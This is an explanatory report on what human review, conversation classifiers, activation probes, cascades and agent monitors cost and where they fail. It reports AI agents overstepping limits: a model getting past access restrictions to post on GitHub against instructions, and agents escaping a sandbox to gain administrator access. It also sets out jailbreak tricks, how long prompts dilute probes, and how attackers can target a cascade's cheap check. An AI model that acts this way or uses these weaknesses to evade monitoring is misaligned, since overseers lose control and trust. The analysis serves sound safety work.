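People clicking through permission requests usually want to get on with their own work. Programmers reviewing a colleague's pull request are doing part of their job and have more time, so pull requests are a fairer test of human review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

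The company met the extra demand with automated review rather than faster human review. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviews also became less likely to include comments. The share of all pull requests with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half.

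Because the total had tripled, the 21% share amounted to about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before, from 1.5 times as many reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Each reviewer seems to have had a roughly fixed amount of careful review to give and to have silently approved everything beyond that. The extra load doesn't seem to have reduced that amount, as it would if reviewers were wearing out. Comments are only a rough sign of care, though, since someone can read a change closely and find nothing to say about it.

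He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the lost human review had caught few problems. But the researchers point out that these measures miss security incidents, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Safety reviews exist mainly to prevent rare, severe harm, which could go years without showing up in a company's rate of undone changes.

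The company also had unusually good conditions for AI coding, with unlimited use of the tools, so other firms may have changed less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers more organisations, looking at the public AI projects of 224 of them on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI were formally reviewed by someone other than their author. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may explain it.

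### Asking about the right cases

If people have a roughly fixed amount of careful attention, it matters where they direct it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human review different AI systems need to reach the same standard. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, gave 16 systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence rating. A clinician would then review every answer rated below a threshold.

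The reliability of the whole arrangement, R, depends on the share of cases that people review, h, and on the system's accuracy a on the cases it keeps:

R = (1 − h) × a + h × 0.9

The 0.9 is the assumed success rate of a human reviewer. The researchers set each system's threshold using half of the cases, aiming five points above the target to leave a margin, and tested it on the other half.

Without human review, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Applying the formula to the test results gives an accuracy of about 84% for Sonnet 5 on the cases people didn't review, and about 78% for GPT-5.4.

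Some systems gave confidence scores that were almost useless for this purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values across all 750 cases, and no threshold met the target without sending every case to review. A company that chooses between systems by accuracy alone could therefore pay much more in wages than it expected.

The exact review shares are somewhat uncertain. Both main systems overshot the target, with estimated reliabilities of 82.8% and 85.6%, partly because of the safety margin. Chatrath and colleagues also call the review share at a single target a noisy measure.

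A bigger weakness is that nobody measured the human reviewers' accuracy. It is assumed to be 90% whether a clinician reviews ten cases or a thousand, even though approval fatigue would lower it as cases accumulate. The researchers did calculate the minimum reviewer accuracy each system needed to qualify, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A tired clinician who got 80% right would therefore disqualify GPT-5.4. If reviewers are wrong one time in ten and the systems do no better on the cases they keep, even perfect routing could not raise overall accuracy above 90%.

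### What good human review would cost

Doubts about this kind of supervision are much older than AI agents. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The more an automated system does, the less its operators practise the work, so they are least prepared to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. It cites Ben Green, a critic of rules that require human oversight of government algorithms, among others, to argue that appointing an overseer does not make oversight reliable. It also objects that most of the burden now falls on users, who are told to check everything but given few means of doing so. Under the EU's AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems are supposed to stay alert to automation bias, but this legal duty does not reduce their fatigue.

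Careless approval can also make the next model worse. Developers often treat approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, an agent may learn to write confident, simplified summaries that make careful review less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but do not measure how often it happens.

The paper recommends changing how human review works rather than abandoning it. Developers would add deliberate friction, for example by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. An agent could also complete a logical unit of work before presenting its changes, so that the reviewer makes one informed decision instead of twenty hasty ones. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and choose reviewers who gain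 nothing from approving the agent's actions. The paper stresses that better tools alone would not be enough, because no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't understand the work.

Mitchell and colleagues do not estimate the cost of these measures, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that recording a judgement first lengthens a one-minute review to three minutes. A ten-minute break in every hour would require 1.2 times as many staff, and one day a week of unaided practice would require 1.25 times as many again. Together these would multiply the cost by 3 × 1.2 × 1.25 = 4.5, raising the cost of a review in the invented million-action service from 50 cents to $2.25. On the same budget, the company could review only 22% as many actions. An agent that needs forty approvals in a row would wait two hours instead of forty minutes.

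That could still be worthwhile if the company can tell which 22% to review. Presenting changes in batches would save some of the time. For an ordinary user of a coding agent, however, almost all of the cost would be new, because users now do the reviewing themselves, unpaid, and a separate reviewer with no stake in the result would need a salary.

People may also resist being asked to approve more actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI, so a company that adds approval steps could lose customers.

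One of their cheaper proposals is to plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewer catches. In the invented service, a reviewer who handles 480 actions a day would see a harmful one about once every 21 working days, which is far too rare to show whether they are still paying attention. If 2% of requests were planted, the reviewer would see about ten a day, for about 2% more work. The company could then vary the number of requests and measure when its own reviewers start to miss errors, instead of assuming how fatigue affects them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge its staff when the real problem is the number of requests it sends them.

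## What does it cost to screen every conversation with a model?

A popular chatbot holds too many conversations for people to read, so developers screen them with classifiers. Claude Code's auto mode can skip the check on harmless steps such as opening a file, but a developer worried about chemical weapons has to check every conversation, because any user could ask for help making one. The computing bill then grows with every word that users send and the model writes.

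In January 2025, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers added almost a quarter to the cost of running a model. A year later, Anthropic put the overhead of their successor at about 1%. Some of the saving came from newer models and better engineering, and the rest from giving most conversations only a check that uses very little compute.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get past a model's safety training and make it answer requests it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works on nearly any question in a field, which makes it especially dangerous because a beginner trying to build a weapon would need help with most of the many steps.

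*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tried to stop such attacks. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list in plain English of topics to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and topics to allow, such as the properties of household chemicals. A language model wrote example questions and answers for each topic. The researchers then made more examples by translating and rephrasing these and adding known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the full set. As with the principles in Constitutional AI, Anthropic can respond to a new threat by changing the list and generating new examples.

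One classifier reads what the user sends. The other reads the model's answer as it appears and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there. Checking the answer as it appears is more complicated than checking it once it is finished, but it lets users start reading without waiting for the whole answer.

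Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. Anthropic paid $95,000 for partial successes and surveys. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

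The refusal and overhead figures that people usually quote come from a later version, which used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests it stopped 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Sonnet without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and had an overhead of 23.7%. No human team attacked this version, so the reassuring human test and these tolerable figures come from different systems. Wider coverage also increased refusals. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

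To estimate the overhead, Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and priced the tokens at Anthropic's public rates. The average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. The classifiers processed nearly all the text that Sonnet did, so the 23.7% overhead mostly reflects the price difference between Haiku and Sonnet. The same classifiers would add a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model.

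The first generation did not remain unbeaten. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

### How a cascade lowers the cost

A cascade puts a cheap check in front of an expensive one, like the two stages of the classifier in auto mode. The expensive check sees only the cases that the cheap one finds suspicious, so the cost is

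cost per case = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ is the cost of the expensive check, and e is the escalation rate, the share of cases that the cheap check passes on.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* uses illustrative overheads of 0.1% for a lightweight check and 25% for a large classifier, because Anthropic keeps the true figures confidential. If the lightweight check screens everything and sends 2% of cases to the large classifier, the total overhead is 0.1% + 0.02 × 25% = 0.6%. Running the large classifier on everything would add about forty times as much overhead.

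The developer gives up some recall in return:

recall = r₁ × r₂

Here r₁ is the share of harmful cases that the cheap check passes to the expensive one, and r₂ is the share of those cases that the expensive check catches. If both are 95%, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of harmful cases. In the invented service, where 100 of a million daily actions are harmful, the cheap check would pass on 95 of the harmful actions and the expensive check would catch about 90 of those.

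The rate r₂ covers only the cases the cheap check passes on, so it depends on whether the two checks miss the same harmful actions. Run on everything, the expensive check might miss five of the 100 harmful actions. If the cheap check misses the same five, the cascade still catches 95. If it misses five others, the cascade catches 90. A developer who tests the two checks separately and multiplies their catch rates is assuming that their mistakes are unrelated.

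A cascade also reduces false alarms. In this example, the cheap check sends 20,000 actions a day to the expensive check, and nearly all of them are harmless. If the expensive check wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the service blocks about 200 of them, or 0.02% of all its actions. A false alarm from the cheap check uses some computing but doesn't bother a user, so the developer can set that check to send on anything slightly suspicious. This raises r₁, but it also raises e.

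In experiments by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, cascades cut the cost of screening by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance. Some cascades did slightly better than the expensive classifier alone, because the cheap check had already cleared harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged by mistake. But none of the attacks in those experiments came from people trying to beat these particular checks, and an attacker who knows about a cascade will aim at its weaker part.

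### From two classifiers to a probe

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built its new system, beginning with a change that made screening more expensive. The first generation judged questions and answers separately, and attackers exploited this by, for example, telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that its answer looked harmless without the question. These tricks often made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The researchers worried that someone would find a trick that reduced the model's capability less.

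An exchange classifier reads each answer together with the question. With this classifier in place, attackers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often, but the computing cost rose by 50% because a larger model now had to read the answers.

The researchers then tried a cascade, in which a model about a third the size of the main classifier screened every exchange and passed on about 10%. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The small model accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report, so passing on fewer exchanges would have saved little. The complete cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but switching to an updated main classifier had already cut compute by a factor of three, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of less than two.

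To save much more, they needed an even cheaper first check, and they found one inside the model they were guarding. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which the model normally uses once and discards. A probe is a very small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

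p = σ(w·x + b)

A probe multiplies each of the guarded model's activations by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. This takes little extra computation because the model already produces the activations when it processes the text. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. A probe can also score the text while the model is writing it, so it adds almost no delay.

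Training the probe was more complicated, because it has to score every token but each training example has only one label, for the whole exchange. Two conversations may open with the same innocent question before one becomes dangerous, and ordinary training would push the probe's score for that opening towards 50%. The researchers gave more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so that the probe could score the opening as harmless and raise the score later. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

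On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe caught almost as many harmful answers as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

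The cost formula now gives almost nothing for the probe, plus 0.055 × 1 unit for the classifier. That is 7.9 times less than the 0.43 units of the previous cascade, and Cunningham and colleagues report a saving of roughly eight times. Their results for all four systems were:

| System | Computing (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
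| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline saving of 40 times is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive version. Relative to the first generation, the saving is about 29 times. Anthropic's figure of about 1% overhead is for Claude Opus 4 traffic, but the system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, for which the percentage would be higher. Even so, a company that spends $100 million a year on inference would have paid about $24 million for screening at the overhead reported in 2025, and would pay around $1 million at 1%.

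On a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of traffic with the first-generation system in the newer study to 0.05% with the final one. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from the chemical weapons classifiers of 2025, which the researchers tested on a sample of 5,000 conversations. The two intermediate versions in the newer study refused even less than the final one.

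The evidence that the new system is harder to break is promising but limited. In more than 1,700 hours of trying, attackers found no universal jailbreak and one serious vulnerability, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. If the new system were as vulnerable as the first generation, the same number of attempts would find about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

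Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a cascade to protect against misuse of biology. Its first check is a fast classifier that only detects whether a conversation is about biology. This check is easy to build, but it also escalates harmless conversations such as students' biology homework, so its escalation rate depends on how many customers work in the field. Anthropic's first check screens for signs of harm, which should keep the rate low even for a service that many scientists use.

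Scientists still face more unnecessary refusals than other users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more for people asking about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The refusal rate in a university laboratory can therefore be much higher than the 0.05% across all traffic. Once screening adds only 1% to computing costs, refusals may be the larger part of the safety tax. Anthropic added to them by running Fable 5 with a wide safety margin.

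### How long inputs defeat a probe

A probe is cheap to run because it does little computation, but this simplicity also makes it fragile when the text differs from its training examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which an attack request came before, after or in the middle of ordinary computer code.

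The simplest probe averaged its scores over the whole prompt and missed 99% of these attacks. A 50-token request in a 900,000-token prompt gets less than 0.006% of the weight in that average, so even a very high score for the request barely changes the result. An attention probe, which learns to give important tokens more weight, still missed 88%.

One solution was to train on long prompts as well, which reduced the misses to 1.3%. But the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues found a cheaper solution by changing the probe's design. The probe they selected takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so the harmless code around a short attack doesn't lower its score. This probe missed 3% of the long attacks, although it was trained only on short prompts.

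When a probe uses the highest score, longer prompts are more likely to trigger false alarms because they contain more text that could score high by mistake. The selected probe flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Another version, which used the highest scores of individual tokens, caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, too many for any company to have used it.

The researchers compared their probes with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read and classified each prompt. The selected probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than these models.

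| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that a model disguised as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |

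The probe does surprisingly well on several rows and badly on the disguised attacks, a difference that an overall score hides. On the paper's main measure, which gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, the probe had an error of 2.64% and Flash had 2.04%. That weighting makes sense for a product in which almost all prompts are harmless, but the figures don't mean that either check misses only 2–3% of attacks. According to the paper's text, one of the other probes outperformed all the language models, but the main results table gives that probe an error of 2.50%, which is worse than Flash's.

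Kramár and colleagues then combined the two checks in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe lets through prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one as harmful. Flash reads only the prompts in between. The cascade's recall is the share of attacks that the probe flags outright, plus the share that it passes to Flash and Flash then catches. It is no longer r₁ × r₂, because the probe can now flag an attack by itself.

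A cascade that screened prompts with a probe and passed 8% of them to Flash, a language model, had a lower overall error than either check alone. One version of the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the results are good evidence that a cascade can match the language model at a much lower cost, but weaker evidence that it is more accurate. Passing too many prompts to Flash made the results worse, because Flash then overruled the probe on prompts the probe had classified correctly.

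Google has since used the researchers' findings to put probes into its public Gemini products. The researchers say their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and that it may be impossible for any current method to reduce it much.

### Which cases deserve the expensive check?

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* that sending the cases the probe is unsure about to an expensive check is often a poor use of that check, because it may be no better than the probe on those cases. The probe may also be confident and wrong, and then its mistake never reaches the expensive check.

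Two examples come from a task in which a probe and a large language model classify conversations as high-stakes or low-stakes. In one, a medical assistant receives a report on a wrist scan. The probe correctly gives it only a 5% chance of being high-stakes. But that score is fairly close to the middle of the scores in its batch, so a method based on uncertainty passes the case to the large model, which wrongly classifies it as high-stakes. In the other, a user asks how to damage someone's car. The probe wrongly classifies this as low-stakes with high confidence, so the uncertainty method doesn't pass it to the large model, which would have classified it correctly.

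Pona and colleagues therefore define the value of passing on a case as

v = P_expensive(correct answer) − P_probe(correct answer)

For the wrist scan, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.95 and the large model gave it almost 0, so v is −0.95 and using the large model makes the result worse. For the damaged car, v is close to +1. Calculating v requires the correct answer, which isn't known for a new case, so the researchers trained a second probe to predict v from the activations. They sent a case to the large model only if the predicted v exceeded a threshold.

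When at most 35% of cases could be passed to the "expensive" model, this method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than an uncertainty method that always used its full quota. The advantage grew to 6.6 points when the "expensive" model was weak and did worse than the probe on average. In that experiment, this method passed on only about 35% of cases even when it was allowed to pass on 80%, because further checks would not have helped. The uncertainty method passed on the full 80% and was less accurate.

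The method also comes with a statistical guarantee on the share of cases passed on. A company chooses a limit, such as 30%, and the method tests possible thresholds on past cases. It accepts a threshold only if the tests give at least 90% confidence that the long-run share will stay within the limit. In 500 trials with a 30% limit, the share went over in 3% of trials with the strong model and 4% with the weak one, well within the 10% the guarantee allows.

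A company can ask for a guarantee on accuracy instead, but not on both. With a target of 80% accuracy and the strong model, the method fell short in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% for simply choosing a threshold that had looked good on past cases. The more reliable method also cost more, because it passed on an average of 45% of cases, compared with 21% for the simpler approach. In about a third of trials, it found no threshold that it could guarantee would meet the target.

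The budget guarantee limits how many conversations go to the expensive check, but long conversations cost more to check, so the bill could still exceed the company's plan. The guarantee also depends on future traffic resembling the past cases. The percentages are a poor guide to a real service, because about half of the test conversations were high-stakes. If only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a company would hope to send far fewer than 35% to the expensive check.

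### Where cascades break

A news story about an epidemic could lead many more people to ask about viruses, and the cheap check might pass most of their questions to the expensive one. If the escalation rate in the earlier example rose from 2% to 10%, the overhead would rise from 0.6% to 2.6%. The average overhead would still be low, but a company that had set aside enough computers to run the expensive check on 2% of cases would need five times as many. Until it got them, it could make users wait or raise the cheap check's threshold, which would let more harmful cases through.

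A developer also has to train and test a new probe for every model it releases, because a probe reads the activations of one particular model. A separate classifier reads ordinary text, so it can screen conversations for several models. The probe is cheaper for a company with a few very popular models. If a company offers many versions to small groups of customers, the fixed cost of building probes may outweigh the saving in computing.

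Shared mistakes also limit how much a second check can help. If both checks flag a harmless chemistry lecture, the second won't correct the first's false alarm. Anthropic's system averages the two scores, so a high score from one check can make up for a low score from the other, but not if both miss the same attack. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the Haiku classifier disagreed more than two ordinary classifiers did, which is encouraging. But both were trained on examples based on the same constitution, so both could easily miss a danger that its writers did not think of.

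The most serious weakness is that the expensive check can't catch a harmful case that the cheap check lets through. If attackers find a way to lower r₁ from 95% to 50%, overall recall can't exceed 50%, however much the company spends on the expensive classifier. The company may not notice the drop, because the missed cases look like harmless traffic.

The company could look for harmful actions that the cheap check misses by sending a random sample of the apparently safe cases to the expensive check. In the invented service, sampling 1% of those cases would add about 0.25% to the overhead. At a recall of 95%, the cheap check misses five harmful actions a day, so the sample would contain one about every 20 days, and the company would need many months to measure r₁ with any precision. Planting known attacks in the traffic, as one might plant errors to test a human reviewer, would give an answer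 within hours. That answer would cover only the kinds of attack the company already knows about.

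## What does it cost to monitor AI agents while they work?

Monitoring an agent adds more overhead than screening a conversation because the monitor has more to process and less time to respond. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated the overhead of monitoring its most capable agents at about 20%, while Anthropic reports about 1% for screening conversations.

### Why agents take more watching

Approval gates check one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this was not enough for a model that could work on one problem for many hours. Each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused its limited internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads everything the agent has done so far. The monitor can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

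Reading whole trajectories can take a lot of computing. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens to the record. A monitor that reads the record once, at the end, reads 200,000 tokens. A monitor that starts again from the beginning after every step reads

1,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + … + 200) = 20,100,000 tokens

which is about 100 times as many. Checking every 20 steps brings this down to 1.1 million, but the agent can then take up to 20 steps before anyone notices a problem. A monitor can also save its earlier calculations and continue from them. That avoids most of the repetition, but the calculations take up memory for as long as the agent works.

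Even the full record of an agent's actions may not show whether one of them was harmful. Deleting a folder may be routine or disastrous, depending on what the folder held. If an agent claims that it only ran a local test, the network logs are better evidence of where it connected. At the scale of a large developer, another agent usually looks up this information, which takes additional computing.

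Agents can also do harm that no later check can undo. In one internal test, OpenAI told its long-running model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on took entries as pull requests on GitHub, and the model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access to submit one. OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other competitors had already used the new method in their own entries. This did little damage, but closing the pull request would also have been too late if the model had posted a password or a patient's records.

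### Blocking and asynchronous monitors

A blocking monitor, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, must finish checking an agent's action before the action proceeds. If each check takes five seconds, the checks add 200 seconds to a task that needs forty actions. An asynchronous monitor examines each action while or after it happens, so it doesn't delay the agent.

Blocking and asynchronous monitors need about the same amount of computing to read the same text, but a blocking monitor needs it immediately. The company must have enough computers for the busiest minute of the day, and the processors that run the agent may sit idle while it waits for the monitor. An asynchronous monitor can work through a queue when demand is low, but the longer the text waits in the queue, the longer any harm can continue before the monitor detects it.

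The amount of harm prevented depends on speed too. Google DeepMind published a roadmap for controlling its agents on June 18, 2026, which treats them as possible insider threats, like disloyal employees. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), the roadmap proposes to measure monitoring by its coverage, its ability to detect problems and its response time. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of what monitoring achieves:

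share of harm prevented = coverage × recall × (1 − T/D)

Coverage is the share of activity that the monitor examines. T is the time from the start of the harm until someone stops it, and D is the time the harm would take to run its course. The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily, and if T is longer than D, monitoring prevents nothing. For a monitor with full coverage and 90% recall, the results are:

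| Time the harm takes | Blocking monitor | Asynchronous monitor, harm stopped after 18 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 90% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 90% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 90% | 87% |

An asynchronous monitor does nearly as well as a synchronous one against an attack that unfolds over many hours, and it doesn't slow the agent down. It is useless against the deletion of a database unless the company has a backup.

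A company can therefore make only the hard-to-undo actions wait for a check. If 2% of actions are hard to undo, the agent with forty actions waits four seconds on average instead of 200. Deciding which actions should wait is difficult. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model showed that a series of individually minor steps can lead to serious harm, and such steps would go through unchecked.

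False alarms are also more disruptive when a monitor can block an agent's actions. DeepMind ran a prototype asynchronously on about a million tasks by coding agents, and most of the events it flagged came from the agent misunderstanding or being overzealous, without hostile intent. A blocking monitor would have interrupted someone's work each time. DeepMind then used what it had learned to build a live monitor for an agent called Gemini Spark. Running a monitor asynchronously first seems a sensible way to find out how often it is wrong before letting it block actions.

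OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that blocking also limits what a developer can learn about how the model would have behaved otherwise.

### OpenAI's monitors before and after Hugging Face

In March 2026, OpenAI described its first system for monitoring its own coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read each session after it ended, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and sent suspicious cases to people. This was about the least disruptive arrangement possible because agents never waited for the monitor, but it could not prevent anything that happened during a session. Blockchain News reported that OpenAI planned to move towards checking high-risk actions before they ran.

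Four months later, agents based on an unreleased OpenAI research model escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, during a test of their hacking ability. They ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to Diario TI (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where its monitors for misalignment (behaviour the developer does not intend) were not running. Coverage in the formula above was therefore zero, so the quality of the monitors made no difference.

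OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced an expansion of monitoring on August 18. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that under the new rules, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors had to cover all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involved tools. For Astra, a stronger, then-unreleased OpenAI model, they had to cover all inference that involved tools.

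Under this system, probes inspect the model's activations at every token it writes, and automated investigators examine whatever the probes flag. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't confirm that a serious alert is false within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. An agent could carry on for about an hour after the system first detected a problem, which is much better than waiting for the session to end but too slow to stop something like deleting a database.

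### What "roughly 20%" leaves out

OpenAI estimates that its new safety monitoring adds an overhead of "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* notes that this figure is not a share of the company's processors, budget or researchers, and that the overhead depends heavily on the type of work.

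The effect on the company's total computing depends on how much of it the monitors cover:

increase in total computing = 20% × share monitored

Monitoring raises OpenAI's total computing by 2% if monitored inference makes up a tenth of it, and by 10% if it makes up half. The Next Web notes that OpenAI did not disclose this share, so outsiders can't calculate what the system costs.

The estimate covers only inference, so it also leaves out the wages of the people who write a monitor's instructions, test it and read its alerts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the documented workweeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, partly through new hires and partly because existing researchers moved from other work. Those workweeks cover far more than monitoring, and the company doesn't say how many were spent on the monitors.

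OpenAI also introduced monitoring alongside tighter isolation of its training environments. Help Net Security reports that this required substantial engineering work and led to significant costs and delays in OpenAI's research. Besides a two-week pause in some training, many Astra workloads stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure environments. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company's safety requirements slow the release of models. For a company racing its competitors, delaying a major model by a few weeks could easily cost more than the computing used for monitoring.

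An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the 20% reflects internal research and that customers won't be charged for it, according to The Next Web.

Monitoring agents has a much higher overhead than screening conversations, partly because OpenAI's monitors do more. They check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards, in work that may run for hours, and they investigate what they find.

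Even a 20% monitoring overhead is cheap compared with human review. If each action in the invented service uses two cents' worth of inference, the agents' inference costs $20,000 a day and monitoring adds $4,000, less than 1% of the $500,000 a day that one-minute human reviews would cost.

### Four layers of checks

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) divides the system into four layers, followed by a human response. Diario TI and the Indian business channel NDTV Profit describe what each layer does.

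| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Probes | The model's activations |
| 1 | A language model | Recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's full history, plus the results of code that the investigator runs in isolation |
| 3 | A further automated investigation, for sensitive work | Network logs, system records and earlier incidents |

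This is a cascade like those used to screen conversations, but with more stages and a more expensive final stage. Layer 2 has two kinds of investigator. One looks for security problems that need immediate action, such as an agent that has left its sandbox. The other looks for behaviour that may be worth studying even when it poses no immediate danger, so part of the monitoring cost goes to research.

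OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms in return. It is still assessing whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. The sample sounds small, but it can be the largest part of a cascade's cost. With the illustrative figures from the discussion of conversation screening, where a probe adds 0.1%, a large classifier adds 25% and the probe flags 2% of cases, the overhead rises from 0.6% to

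0.1% + (0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) × 25% ≈ 1.8%

The random sample triples the cost because it sends more activity to the large classifier than the probe does.

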